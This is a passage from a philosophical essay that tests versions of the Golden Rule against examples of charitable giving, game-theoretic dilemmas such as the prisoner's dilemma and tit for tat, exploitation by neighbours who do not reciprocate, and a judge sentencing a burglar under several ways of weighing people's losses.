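Dev is not the only person she has to consider. Clara has $1,000 to spare, and if she gives him so much that she cannot pay her rent, she also does something to her landlord. She would probably object, in the landlord's place, to a tenant who gave away the rent, and if so she may not do it. (If she were as relaxed about rent as Tapper's creditor is about his $100, this limit would disappear.)

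| What Clara asks | Gifts it rules out | Gifts it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What would I like in Dev's place? | Anything under $4,000 | $4,000 |
| What could I reasonably expect from someone with my income? | Anything under the amount she judges reasonable | That amount or more |
| What would I accept that I owed, as the giver? | None, but it rules out a claim to her whole pay | Any amount, including nothing |
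| In Dev's place, would I object to a gift this small? | Amounts she would object to | All larger amounts |
| In my landlord's place, would I object to a tenant giving away the rent? | Amounts that use up the rent | Amounts she can spare from the rest |

Luke 6:30 would not settle the amount either. It rules out turning Dev away, but if Clara has to give whatever people ask for, the amount depends on how much they request.

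### How much priority to give oneself

Parfit imagines an earthquake in which you can save either your own leg or the life of a stranger called Black. If the choice were hers, Black could not rationally save your leg and let herself die, so it is doubtful that she could rationally consent to your saving it. If she could not, a principle that allowed you to treat people only in ways they could rationally consent to would require you to give up your leg, and might even require you to give up your child's leg. Parfit thinks many people will find these conclusions hard to believe, and considers weakening the principle. On the weaker version, the fact that someone could not rationally consent to an act would count strongly against it, but a parent's special duties, or a limit on the sacrifices anyone has to make, could outweigh that fact.

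Gensler's formula does not have this problem in the same form. You can desperately want someone to save your life and still not object if he refuses to lose a leg to do it. Anyone who would object must make the same sacrifice when the roles are reversed. The drawback, again, is that the limit on sacrifice depends on each person's own attitudes.

Pogge thinks the Golden Rule cannot work as a strict criterion of right and wrong but contains an important insight about how much people can ask of one another. People may give their own interests some priority over those of others, but the same standard for how much should apply to everyone. A person cannot reasonably demand that others give her interests more weight than she gives theirs.

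Suppose that losing $600 would lower Clara's well-being by 2 units and that receiving it would raise Dev's by 30. If she counts her own interests ten times as heavily as his, her loss counts as 20, which is less than 30, so she gives him the money. If she counts them twenty times as heavily, her loss counts as 40 and she keeps it. Either multiplier is acceptable under Pogge's standard, as long as she accepts the same one from other people when she is in need. People violate the standard if they use one multiplier when giving and another when asking, which is probably a common fault. Victor meets it even though his multiplier is enormous, because he doesn't expect anyone else's to be smaller.

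Parfit's last version of the Golden Rule, as the commentary gives it, in effect sets the multiplier at one. We must imagine living the lives of everyone our act affects, including our own, with their relevant traits, and treat everyone as we would then rationally choose. If Clara were going to live both lives, she would gladly lose 2 units in one to gain 30 in the other. She would reason the same way about each further person in need, until another gift would harm her as much as it helped the recipient. By then she might have given away the spare $1,000 and some of the comforts she now counts as necessities. Parfit recognised that someone who really lived both lives would get back in one what she lost in the other, whereas Clara just loses the money. For this reason he thought the rule theoretically inferior to some other impartial principles.

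Sidgwick's principle of benevolence is equally strict, requiring each of us to value another's good as much as our own. He softened it in practice by arguing that people usually do the most good by looking after a limited number of others, mostly those close to them. This argument would help Clara explain why she pays for her mother's glasses before a stranger's, but it would not justify a weekend away that makes Dev lose his job.

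A definite figure has to come from somewhere else. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) wrote that rich people ought to transfer at least ten per cent of what they inherit or earn to the poorest people in the world. For Clara that would be about $400 a month, going to people much poorer than Dev. The argument is that the poorest have a stronger moral claim to some of this wealth than its legal owners, not that Clara would want such a transfer in their place. If that is right, it is a mistake to ask how much of her money she should give away, since some of it is not morally hers. Clara cannot use the Golden Rule to decide whether it is right, because her attitude to being refused the money may depend on whose she thinks it is.

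### Tapper's two complaints about benevolence

Tapper's article, published in 2022, finds four faults in the rule:

1. It does not explain how to respond to people who fail to reciprocate.
2. It makes obligations, such as debts, depend on how one would like others to treat one.
3. It is no special help in finding the right occasions for benevolence.
4. It cannot motivate people to be benevolent.

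The $100 debt has already illustrated the complaint about obligations, and the failure to reciprocate needs a separate example, about neighbours. The other two complaints concern benevolence, which Tapper defines as acting primarily for another person's good.

Under the Golden Rule, Clara should decide whether to help Dev by consulting her own wishes and applying the result to him. Tapper asks why she should decide so indirectly when she can simply look at his situation. Her own case is just another case, and she could as easily ask what would be best for some third person. The rule also omits several obvious limits on benevolence, such as not being generous with other people's money and meeting one's obligations first.

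Tapper is right that nobody needs the Golden Rule to see that a courier without a van is in trouble, and the experiments by Eyal and colleagues suggest that people learn more about others' wishes by asking than by imagining. But Clara already knows what Dev needs. She has to decide whether she may keep the money for her weekend away, and her own case differs from others because people tend to make exceptions for themselves. Thinking about a third person could help with that too. If she believes that a colleague with the same income ought to pay for the repair, universalizability already commits her to paying for it. But if she believes that nobody owes Dev anything, imagining herself without a van may change her mind.

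The missing limits are less of a problem if she applies the rule to everyone her gift affects. She would object if someone gave away her money without permission, so she may not give away her sister's. The same reasoning protected her landlord. Tapper's complaint is fair against versions of the rule that consider only the recipient.

Tapper doubts that the Golden Rule would motivate a selfish man. Such a man very much wants others to treat him well, but Tapper sees no reason why noticing this should make him want to treat them well, since he cares only about himself. He might change if he learned that selfishness was making him unhappy, or that other people were worthier than he had supposed, but he would learn neither from the Golden Rule. Gensler suggests that treating others well is in our interest, because they mostly treat us as we treat them. Tapper answers that a clever egoist would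 then be good only to people who are good to him in return. Benevolent people, meanwhile, usually help when they see that someone needs it, without thinking about their own wishes.

Parfit thought the rule might be the most psychologically effective way to make us more impartial, because it makes us imagine ourselves in other people's positions. Tapper objects that the rule only requires us to think about how we would like others to treat us. That is true of the literal reading, but the same-situation reading does require this imagining. The psychological evidence on whether it makes us more impartial is mixed. Experiments by Batson and colleagues give the idea some support in cases like Clara's, where the other person is plainly worse off, but Schwitzgebel's study of appeals for charity gives it none.

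This is too little to support Parfit's hope, but it counts against the claim that the rule has no power to motivate. Tapper's selfish man is also an extreme case, and Tapper agrees that most people are neither saints nor egoists. Clara may care a little about Dev and more about her weekend, but she may also dislike the thought of refusing him something she would resent being refused herself. The rule can motivate her through that dislike. If she felt nothing of the kind, the rule might not motivate her, but it could still be correct about what she owed.

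## Two neighbours: the rule as a function to maximise, and the neighbour who cheats

Clara had to decide how much to give, while Dev could only wait for her answer. Neighbours or friends usually both have a choice, and each one's choice affects how well the other does. Bergstrom (2009), in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games Among Family and Neighbors*, uses game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, to work out what happens when two people follow the same moral maxim towards each other. In some of these games, two followers of the Golden Rule both end up worse off than two selfish people would. An older worry is that if only one neighbour follows the rule, the other can exploit him.

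### Four maxims as functions

In a symmetric game, both players have the same options, and if they swapped actions, they would swap payoffs. Let u(x, y) be my payoff when I take action x and my neighbour takes action y. Each player's own action comes first, so my neighbour's payoff is u(y, x). These are private payoffs, which leave out any moral concern for the other player. Bergstrom turns four maxims into instructions for choosing x when my neighbour takes action y.

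| Maxim | What I maximise |
|---|---|
| Love your neighbour as yourself | u(x, y) + u(y, x) |
| Do unto others as you would have them do unto you | u(y, x) |
| Do not do to others what you would not want done to you | u(x, y), but only using actions that keep u(y, x) at least as high as u(y, x₀) |
| Act only on a maxim you can will as universal law | u(x, x) |

The symbol x₀ stands for a neutral action, which neither harms nor benefits the neighbour. The negative form therefore lets me pursue my own interests as long as I leave him no worse off than the neutral action would. Bergstrom notes that counting a failure to help as a harm could make the negative form equivalent to the positive form. Under the Kantian maxim, I choose the action that would be best for me if my neighbour copied it.

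Under the positive form of the rule, I maximise my neighbour's payoff and ignore my own. Because the game is symmetric, he wants from me what I would want in his place, so the same function also expresses the Platinum Rule. Shaw's objection that tastes differ cannot apply here, so any bad results must have another cause.

### Two friends and a bottle of whisky

Two friends drink cheap scotch. Each is thinking of buying the other an $80 bottle for Christmas. Neither has bought one for himself, because each values it at only $60. If neither gives, each has a payoff of 0. If only one gives, he loses $80 and the other gains $60. If both give, each spends $80 and receives something worth $60 to him, so each loses $20.

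Someone who loves his neighbour as himself keeps his money, because giving the bottle lowers the total by 20 whatever the friend does. A Kantian keeps it too, because he prefers 0 each to a loss of 20 each. A follower of the negative form also keeps it, because doing so harms nobody. But a follower of the positive form buys the bottle, because it would raise his friend's payoff by 60. If both follow the positive form, they exchange bottles and are both worse off than if they had given nothing.

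In Bergstrom's redistribution game, a coin toss gives one neighbour $100 and the other $20. Each can then give away as much of his prize as he likes. An extra dollar matters more to someone who has less, so if the neighbours love each other as themselves, the winner hands over $40 and each ends up with $60. (The draft says $50, which must be a slip, since the prizes total $120.) Kantians make the same transfer, because they would rather be sure of $60 than have an even chance of $100 or $20. Under the negative form, nobody gives anything. Two followers of the positive form each hand over their whole prize, so the winner ends up with $20 and the loser with $100, which is just as unequal as before.

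Haller (2024), in *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare*, describes a couple with a similar problem, who have one ticket to a sold-out concert. Each must choose whether to stay in or go out. If both go out, they have dinner together, worth 4 to each. If both stay in, they have a pleasant evening worth 3 each. If only one goes out, that person uses the ticket and gets 8, while the other stays home alone and gets 2. Two selfish people both go out and get 4 each. If each cares only about the other's payoff, both stay in to let the other use the ticket, so nobody uses it and they get 3 each.

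Such cases are to be expected. If the players of a two-person game do better by maximising each other's payoffs than by maximising their own, exchanging their payoffs in every outcome produces a game in which this kind of generosity hurts them both. Selfish players of the new game behave as the generous players did in the old one, and generous players behave as the selfish ones did.

Game theorists call an outcome a Berge equilibrium when each player's payoff is as high as the others can make it, given what that player does. Larbani and Zhukovskii (2017), in *Berge Equilibrium in Normal Form Static Games*, present it as a mathematical expression of the Golden Rule. They also report that the mathematician Konstantin Vaisman found a flaw in it, that a player can end up with less than he could have guaranteed himself, and added a condition to exclude such outcomes. The condition would exclude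 the exchange of bottles, since either friend could have guaranteed himself at least 0 by keeping his $80. But the exchange is the gift game's only Berge equilibrium, so the condition leaves the friends without guidance on what to do instead.

### The giver's missing costs

These results count against the Golden Rule only if following it means maximising u(y, x). To see what this function leaves out, suppose my neighbour and I already do the same amount of work for each other, and each of us can do slightly more. Let u₁ be the change in my payoff when I do slightly more, and u₂ the change in my payoff when my neighbour does.

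A selfish person stops where u₁ = 0, when more work would no longer benefit him. If I love my neighbour as myself, I count both the change in my payoff, u₁, and the change in his, which is u₂ because the game is symmetric, so I stop where u₁ + u₂ = 0. As a Kantian, I imagine both of us doing more, which would change my payoff by u₁ + u₂. This gives the same equation, which is why these two maxims often agree. If I maximise u(y, x), I stop only where u₂ = 0, when more help would no longer benefit my neighbour, however tired I am.

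Bergstrom's function therefore matches the version of the rule that required Clara to give away her whole pay because she would have liked to receive it in Dev's place. But I might like to receive something and still not want a friend to give it to me, once I consider what it costs him. If I would rather my friend did not spend $80 on something worth $60 to me, the rule gives me no reason to spend $80 on something worth $60 to him. Bergstrom deliberately excludes this preference by leaving concern for others out of the payoffs. This makes the games easy to analyse, but it means that they test a rule for people who would gladly let a friend spend more on a gift than it is worth to them.

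Gensler's formula gives better answers. I may keep my $80 if I do not object to my friend keeping his, and hardly anyone would object. In the redistribution game, the loser may keep his $20, because he would not expect a poorer neighbour to give him anything if he had won. The winner may keep his $100 only if he would accept a winner doing the same had he lost. The two do not swap prizes, but the formula leaves open how much the winner should give, as it did for Clara.

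Other versions of the rule lead to other functions. Hare's later theory and Parfit's last version count everyone's interests equally, so each of two people would maximise the sum, u(x, y) + u(y, x). Pogge allows people to give their own interests more weight. If Clara counts hers ten times as heavily as Dev's, she in effect maximises her own payoff plus a tenth of his. Bergstrom compares the moral maxims with a prediction of the same form by the biologist William Hamilton. Hamilton expected natural selection to produce organisms that weigh a relative's reproductive success by how closely they are related, with a weight of 1/2 for a full sibling and 1/8 for a cousin. If people cared about well-being in the same proportions, Clara's weight of 1/10 for Dev would be slightly less than her weight for a cousin. Hamilton's prediction might help to explain why people find equal concern for strangers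 so difficult, but it does not show how much concern they owe them.

### The neighbour who does nothing

Tapper imagines two neighbours, Flanders and Simpson. Flanders tries to live by the Golden Rule and helps Simpson whenever he can. Simpson gladly accepts the help but never gives any in return.

Suppose two neighbours share a fence that needs repairs every month, and each decides separately whether to work on it. The payoffs are the ones *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) uses for the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation.

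| | Simpson works | Simpson stays indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Flanders works | 3 each | Flanders 0, Simpson 5 |
| Flanders stays indoors | Flanders 5, Simpson 0 | 1 each |

If Flanders works, Simpson gets 3 by working and 5 by staying indoors. If Flanders stays indoors, Simpson gets 0 by working and 1 by staying indoors. A selfish Simpson stays indoors whatever Flanders does. Two selfish neighbours would therefore both stay indoors and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had worked.

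The function that did badly with the whisky does well here. Each neighbour is better off if the other works, so two followers of the Golden Rule both work and get 3 each. Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011) consider this kind of mutual support a compelling model of cooperation in such dilemmas. The rule can even do better than loving one's neighbour as oneself. Suppose the four payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If Simpson stayed indoors, a loving Flanders who wanted the highest total would stay indoors too, because the total would then be 4, compared with 3 if he worked alone. Two loving neighbours could therefore get stuck at 2 each. Followers of the Golden Rule or the Kantian maxim would work regardless and get 3 each.

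With the original numbers, if Flanders always works and his neighbour Simpson is selfish, Flanders gets 0 every month and Simpson gets 5. Tapper argues that under the Golden Rule Flanders must carry on, because Simpson's behaviour doesn't change how Flanders would like to be treated. According to common sense morality, Flanders may go on helping but has no obligation to. If Simpson is really malicious, helping him might even mean helping him do wrong.

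Tapper presents defenders of the rule with a dilemma. If Flanders must keep helping, the rule rewards people who take advantage of others. If he may stop, he needs a second rule to tell him who deserves his help, and the Golden Rule is no longer the general guide it appeared to be. Jeffrey Reiman tries to reconcile the rule with justice by reading it as a demand for mutual respect. Tapper answers that nobody can produce mutual respect alone, since Flanders cannot make Simpson respect him.

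Gensler's formula offers a way out of the dilemma, because the situation Flanders has to imagine includes what Simpson has done. Flanders asks whether he would object if he had left all the fence repairs to a neighbour for a year and the neighbour then stopped doing them. He would probably think he had no right to complain, and if so, he may stop repairing the fence. The man who refuses to lend his axe to a neighbour who refused to lend him one can use the same argument, provided he would accept such a refusal himself.

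Flanders can reach this conclusion without a separate rule about who deserves help, but he does need an attitude towards people who don't do their share. A more vindictive man might sincerely accept that neighbours who neglect a fence should have their windows broken, and the formula would then let him break Simpson's. Tapper is right that a standard of fair response has to come from outside the formula. But the formula does show that a person can follow the Golden Rule without helping everyone unconditionally.

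### Hobbes's condition

Thomas Hobbes, who praised the rule for being easy to understand, also saw that it could endanger people who followed it when others did not. In *Leviathan* (1651) he describes a state of nature, with no government, in which everyone has a right to do whatever they think will keep them alive. His second law of nature is that a person should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up this right and be content with as much liberty against other people as he would allow them against himself. Hobbes identifies this law with the Golden Rule of the Gospels, although the Gospel wording omits the condition that others be willing too.

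Hobbes thinks that someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would only make himself a prey to others. But he also thinks the laws of nature always bind people in conscience, so Flanders must always want a world in which neighbours keep to them. They bind his actions only when he has enough assurance that others will keep to them too.

In Hobbes's view, this security requires a government that can punish those who cheat. If Flanders and Simpson had to pay a fine worth 3 points for neglecting the fence, Simpson would get only 2 by staying indoors while Flanders worked, and 3 by working. He would then work out of self-interest, and Flanders could follow the rule without being a victim. (Whether a judge who imposes punishments can follow the rule is a separate question.)

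Hobbes's condition protects Flanders, but it makes his conduct depend on a prediction about Simpson. If each of them waits until he is sure of the other, neither will start. The condition also fits Luke's Gospel badly. Tullberg (2012), in *The Golden Rule of Benevolence versus the Silver Rule of Reciprocity*, points out that the verses around the rule include commands to love one's enemies and to lend without expecting anything back. On this reading, the rule requires one-sided generosity, and Tullberg objects that it encourages the cheat, who may go on to harm other people. Flanders may be willing to put up with Simpson's laziness, but Simpson's next neighbour has not agreed to do so.

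### Tit for tat

Axelrod, a political scientist, asked how cooperation could develop among selfish people without a central authority. He invited game theorists to write computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A program could use the history of the match so far to choose its next move. Fourteen programs and one that moved at random all played each other. The winner was the simplest entry, tit for tat, by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. It cooperates on the first move, then copies the other player's last move.

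Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament. He received sixty-two, from six countries, written by computer hobbyists and by professors in several fields. Some entrants had tried to improve on tit for tat, but Rapoport submitted it again and it won again.

The fence shows why a conditional strategy does so well. Suppose the two neighbours play for ten months.

| Flanders's strategy | Simpson's strategy | Flanders's total | Simpson's total |
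|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | Always works | 30 | 30 |
| Always works | Never works | 0 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | Always works | 30 | 30 |
| Tit for tat | Never works | 9 | 14 |

If Flanders always works, Simpson gains 20 points by never working. If Flanders plays tit for tat and Simpson never works, Simpson takes advantage of him only in the first month and then gets 1 point a month, ending up with 16 points fewer than if he had always worked. Flanders still finishes behind him, with 9 points to Simpson's 14. As Axelrod observes, tit for tat succeeds by getting others to cooperate, and it never beats the player it is facing.

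Simpson must not know when the game will end, though. If he knew that the tenth month was the last, he could work for nine months and then stay indoors, for a total of 32 points. Flanders could foresee this and stay indoors in the tenth month too, which would leave Simpson no reason to work in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Neither neighbour can reason this way without knowing which month will be the last.

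They must also be likely enough to meet again, because someone who is about to move house has much less reason to mend the fence. Let w be the chance, each month, that they will still be neighbours the next month. The expected number of months is 1/(1 − w). Against tit for tat, Simpson can expect 3/(1 − w) points if he always works. If he never works, he can expect 5 points in the first month and a total of w/(1 − w) after that. Always working is better if w is more than one half. Simpson could also alternate between staying indoors and working, and always working is better than that if w is more than two thirds.

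Under these conditions, people can cooperate without liking each other. Axelrod's best-known example comes from the trenches of the First World War, where the same small units faced each other for long periods. In the summer of 1915, one British soldier observed that it would be easy to shell the ration wagons and water carts crowding the road behind the German lines, but that the Germans would then stop the British from getting their own rations. Both sides mostly held their fire, against orders.

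Tit for tat resembles the Golden Rule on the first move, when Flanders works without knowing what Simpson will do. After that, it is a rule of repayment in kind, like the one the five-year-olds recited. Tullberg calls it the "Silver Rule" and words it as "do unto others as they do unto you", though that name usually refers to the Golden Rule's negative form, which is a different rule. An Egyptian tale from between 2000 and 1750 BC, *The Eloquent Peasant*, advises people to do things for someone who may return the favour, in order to make him return it. Bergstrom calls this the oldest known golden rule and suggests that it anticipates Kant, but it sounds more like advice on the first move in tit for tat.

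Axelrod contrasts tit for tat with the Golden Rule, which he thinks seems to imply that a player should always cooperate, since that is what everyone wants from the other player. He objects that this gives the other player an incentive to exploit them. The objection works against a literal reading of the rule, but on Gensler's formula, Flanders may play tit for tat if he accepts that others will respond to him in the same way.

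The Golden Rule can also correct tit for tat, the strategy that won two tournaments. Suppose both neighbours play it strictly, and Simpson misses a month because he has flu. The next month, Flanders copies him and stays indoors, while Simpson copies what Flanders did the month before and works. They then swap roles every month, so each alternates between 5 and 0 and averages 2.5, although they could have had 3. Unlike a computer program, Flanders can ask Simpson what happened. If he considers how he would want a neighbour to respond when he was ill, he will overlook the missed month and end the feud.

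Someone can also avoid exploitation without remembering past moves. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, study Kantians who ask whether they would prefer everyone to multiply their contributions by the same factor. For example, suppose each hour that either neighbour works on a shared garden gives both of them 10 points, and that a neighbour who works x hours loses x²/2 points. (The figures are invented to fit their model.) A selfish neighbour works 10 hours, because he would lose more points than he gained by working longer. Two selfish neighbours get 150 points each, while two who each worked 20 hours would get 200 each.

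If a Kantian Flanders applies his test to total hours while a selfish Simpson works 10, Flanders works about 16. He gets 131 points and Simpson gets 212. But Flanders can instead apply the test to the hours each of them works beyond the selfish 10. Simpson's extra hours are zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero, so Flanders cannot imagine Simpson doing more. He therefore does no extra hours either, and both get 150. Two Kantians who use this test can still reach 200 each. Flanders protects himself without abandoning his principle, but he now treats Simpson exactly as a selfish man would. As with Nadia's wish for a surprise party, the result depends on how he describes what he would want everyone to do.

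### Protest and the small group

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the objection from exploitation has merit. If people must treat others well no matter how badly those others behave, they may encourage further abuse. But it replies that the rule doesn't require them to suffer in silence. Flanders can tell Simpson, "You keep taking advantage of me, and it's not OK." Gandhi and Martin Luther King condemned wrongs without taking revenge on the wrongdoers, and their example led onlookers to protest, which made reform harder to resist.

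Flanders can keep working and complain at the same time, so protest is compatible with the rule. Whether it helps depends on how much it embarrasses Simpson. If the embarrassment lowers his payoff by more than 2 points, he no longer gains by staying indoors while Flanders works. If Simpson is shameless, Flanders still gets 0 every month and has the extra trouble of complaining.

The Encyclopedia also admits that protest may not help people who are especially dependent on those who mistreat them. It accuses some churches of using the rule to make wives and mothers accept abuse. As a remedy, it proposes adding a "copper rule" that exploited people should not stay quiet but should defend themselves, with as much understanding as they can manage. This is good advice, but the need for it supports Tapper's claim that the Golden Rule requires a second rule for people who do not reciprocate.

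The Encyclopedia's view of the rule as a guide for small groups suggests a further reply. If Simpson never helps, the others in the group may be slower to help him, and they all understand that nobody has to keep giving to someone who never intends to give back. On this view, critics think the rule leaves its followers defenceless because they consider it apart from the customs that protected those followers.

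Game theory gives this reply some support. Bergstrom notes that when people meet repeatedly, can see what others do and can reward or punish them, almost any pattern of behaviour can become stable. Religious commandments such as the Golden Rule may help a group to settle on one of the better patterns, and prosperous groups are more likely to spread their influence. But if almost any pattern can become stable, a custom's stability doesn't show that it is fair. A village could just as easily settle on a custom in which wives do all the work and everyone disapproves of those who complain.

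Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, identify a different problem with larger groups. Suppose someone is designing a voting procedure for people who all maximise each other's payoffs, as in a Berge equilibrium. The designer does not know how the voters rank the outcomes, and any ranking without ties is possible. The procedure must produce exactly the right outcomes whatever the rankings are, and must never select an outcome if everyone prefers some other one. Savva and colleagues prove that only a dictatorial procedure, which always selects one particular person's favourite outcome, can meet these demands. Two selfish voters face the same restriction, but three or more can use other procedures, such as letting one member choose which of the others will decide.

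The theorem concerns people who try to give each other the highest possible payoff, so it does not apply to those who follow Gensler's formula. But it suggests that a community could not expect its institutions to work better if it replaced ordinary self-interest with Bergstrom's version of the Golden Rule.

If the rule needed a small group to work, it would also lose some of the cases where it seems most useful. The driver who scraped a stranger's car had no reason to expect to meet the owner again, and nobody saw her do it. The owner had done her no favour to repay and could not have retaliated if she had driven off. Tit for tat would have had her leave a note only because it cooperates with everyone on the first move, and a selfish player in a one-move game would not have left one. She left a note because she thought about what she would want if the car were hers.

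## The judge and the convicted criminal

Hobbes wanted a government that could punish people who take advantage of their neighbours. But a judge has to impose the punishments, and hardly anyone wants to be punished. Kant's last objection in the footnote to the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* is that a criminal could therefore use the Golden Rule to argue against the judge.

Suppose a court has convicted Ray of burgling houses. Before the judge passes sentence, Ray asks her whether she would like to go to prison. She admits she would hate it. "Then you can't send me there," he says, "because you should treat me as you would want to be treated."

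On the literal reading, Ray is right. The positive form requires the judge to let him go, and the negative form, which Kant quotes, forbids her to lock him up. Ray could say the same about a fine, since she would not want to pay one. The result is even harder to accept in Pogge's example of a murderer facing many years in jail.

If the judge imagines being Ray, she will probably want to go home too. She can instead consult her present attitude, as Ruth did when deciding whether to stop Martin, and ask whether she now accepts that a court should imprison her if she ever burgles houses. Most people would accept this. Parfit (2002) observes in *What We Could Rationally Will* that most of us would vote for everyone to be coerced to obey certain laws. Similarly, before the discovery of anaesthetics, patients could rationally agree in advance to surgery that they would try to stop once it began.

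A judge with this attitude can consistently imprison Ray. She thinks courts should imprison burglars, including her if she were one, because burglary harms the people who live in the houses. Ray's argument leaves those people out because it considers only him and the judge.

### Leibniz's answer

Leibniz answered the criminal's argument in his unfinished *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice* (c. 1703), about eighty years before Kant used the argument. He replied that the judge must take the place of both the criminal and the other people who have an interest in seeing the crime punished. Priarolo (2017), in *"La place d'autruy". Perspectivism and Justice in Leibniz*, traces the accompanying discussion of the Golden Rule to page 56 of Patrick Riley's English edition. Georg Mollat printed the work in 1885 in a volume of Leibniz's unpublished writings, so Kant almost certainly never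 saw it.

Leibniz cites the Latin saying that Kant calls trivial, but he joins the positive form to the negative and uses the plural *aliis*, "to others". The Gospels also use a plural. These plurals suggest that Ray has no claim to be the only person whose place the judge considers, though grammar cannot settle a moral question.

As Priarolo explains, Leibniz defined justice as "the charity of the wise", a combination of goodness and wisdom. In *Notes on Social Life*, he calls the place of others the true point of perspective in both politics and morality. A judge who considered only Ray would be charitable but not wise, because her kindness to him would put other people at risk. Tapper warned against being generous with other people's money, and the same applies to their safety.

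Leibniz's answer assumes that releasing Ray is a way of treating his neighbours, although the judge never meets them and would not break into their houses herself. The same assumption made the negative form apply to the injured stranger in the ditch. It seems reasonable here, since protecting people like them is part of her job. *The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* concludes more generally from universality that a consistent moral evaluation must cover everyone's interests at once, because what we do to one person may seriously affect others.

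However, people may want a punishment for bad reasons. Suppose a preacher is convicted of heresy, and thousands of townspeople want him jailed. A judge who imagines herself in each of their places will want it thousands of times over. Leibniz would not have approved of jailing him, because he held that laws can be unjust when the people in power lack wisdom or good will. But the judge then has to treat a householder's wish to keep her belongings differently from a crowd's wish to silence a preacher, and she cannot find the difference just by imagining how strong each wish is. Hare faced the same problem with the preferences of persecutors.

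### Partners in wrongdoing

Sidgwick objected in *Methods of Ethics* that the usual wording of the rule is imprecise, because someone might want another person's help in doing wrong and be willing to return it. Paula, for example, has added a $300 family dinner to her travel expenses, and her coworker Greg has also made a false claim for $300. Each wants the other to approve the claim. If they both do so, each treats the other as he or she wants to be treated. They also pass the same-situation test, since neither would object to the other's signature.

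Ray's argument makes the rule forbid something right, because the judge considers only a person who objects to it. Paula and Greg make the rule allow something wrong, because they consider only each other and neither objects. Both cases apply a rule for two people to an act that affects others. The owner of the firm loses $600, and if Paula imagined owning it, she would probably object to employees approving each other's false claims. If so, the rule forbids her to approve Greg's, however much he wants her to.

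This solution works only if the wrongdoing has a victim. Sidgwick wrote of wanting another's cooperation in "sin", which covers more than harm to third parties. If Paula and Greg belonged to a religion that forbids alcohol, they might help each other buy wine without harming anyone. They could imagine themselves in the place of everyone affected and still find no reason to stop. Someone who thinks Paula and Greg are doing wrong has to appeal to something else, such as a duty to God or to oneself.

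### One burglar and three neighbours

Once the judge considers several people, she has to decide what to do when they want different things. Suppose she can give Ray either two years in prison or two years of supervision at home. Prison would lower his well-being by 12 units and supervision by 2. If he stays at home, he will probably burgle the houses of Anna, Ben and Chloe. Allowing for the chance that he will not, each of them can expect to lose 5 units. If he goes to prison, they lose nothing. (The numbers are invented, and all four people are equally well off to begin with.)

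If the judge considers only Ray, she will choose supervision, because he would rather lose 2 units than 12.

If the judge imagines herself in each person's place in turn, she will object to prison as Ray and to supervision as each neighbour. A rule that allows only what she would accept in every place therefore forbids both sentences. She could count the objections, which favour prison three to one. But the count would be the same if each neighbour stood to lose only 1 unit, say from the theft of a flowerpot, while Ray still stood to lose 12 from prison.

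If the judge considers Ray and the three neighbours together, she can compare their total losses under each sentence. They would lose 12 units with prison and 2 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 17 with supervision, so prison is slightly better by this measure. If each neighbour could expect to lose only 3 units, the total loss with supervision would be 11, and supervision would be the better sentence. This method is fair to Ray because it always counts his dislike of prison, but that dislike does not automatically decide the case.

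### Living every life

We can imagine being many people in several ways, not all of which lead to adding up losses. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed in the 1940s that we imagine living each person's life in turn. The judge would imagine going through Ray's life, then Anna's, Ben's and Chloe's, and choose the sentence that would be best for her over all four lives. Losses in different lives then add up like losses in different years of one life, so she would choose prison. An internet forum post, *Computational Morality (Part 1)*, proposes that an artificial general intelligence should make moral decisions this way, taking in the lives of all sentient creatures.

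The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that we imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. The judge would have one chance in four of being Ray and three in four of being a neighbour. Her expected loss is ¼ × 12 = 3 units with prison and ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 5 = 4.25 with supervision, so she would again choose prison. These figures are Lewis's totals divided by four, so the two methods can give different answers only if the choice affects how many people there are.

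Parfit's last version of the Golden Rule also has the judge imagine living everyone's life. But it only requires her to choose rationally, and that need not mean choosing the smallest total loss. Many people would rather have several slightly bad years than one terrible one, even if the slightly bad years were worse in total. A judge who felt that way about whole lives might choose supervision, under which nobody loses more than 5 units.

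Parfit reports that the political philosopher John Rawls objected to Hare's version of this exercise because it may lead people to forget that the lives are separate. The judge, like Clara, would get back in her other lives what she lost in one, but Ray could not, because he has only his own life.

Harsanyi's method avoids part of this difficulty, since the judge imagines living only one life. She accepts a risk of losing 12 units because it comes with a larger chance of avoiding a burglary. But Ray was never offered that gamble. He is certain to get the prison sentence, while other people avoid the burglaries.

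Rawls suggested choosing moral principles behind a "veil of ignorance", where people know nothing about themselves, including their chances of being any particular person. He argued that it would then be rational to make the worst possible outcome as good as possible. Rawls meant this mainly for the basic institutions of a society, but if the judge used this reasoning to sentence Ray, she would choose supervision.

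| Whose position the judge imagines | What she compares | Prison | Supervision | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ray's | His loss | 12 | 2 | Supervision |
| Each person's, one at a time | Objections | Ray objects | The neighbours object | Neither |
| All four, living each life in turn | Total loss | 12 | 17 | Prison |
| One of the four, with equal chances | Expected loss | 3 | 4.25 | Prison |
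| One of the four, with unknown chances | Largest loss | 12 | 5 | Supervision |

Parfit shows how badly Rawls's argument can go wrong outside its intended use. Suppose we must decide how to use scarce medical resources. In one outcome, a woman named Green lives to twenty-five and a thousand other people live to eighty. In the other, Green lives to twenty-six and the thousand live to thirty. By Rawls's argument, we should give Green her extra year, even though each of the others would lose fifty years. Parfit concludes that people who are worse off deserve some priority, but not absolute priority.

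Even a moderate priority can change Ray's sentence. If the judge counts each unit a person loses beyond the fifth as two, the total loss is 5 + (7 × 2) = 19 for prison and still 17 for supervision, so she chooses supervision. She has imagined the same people in the same situations and changed only how she combines their losses.

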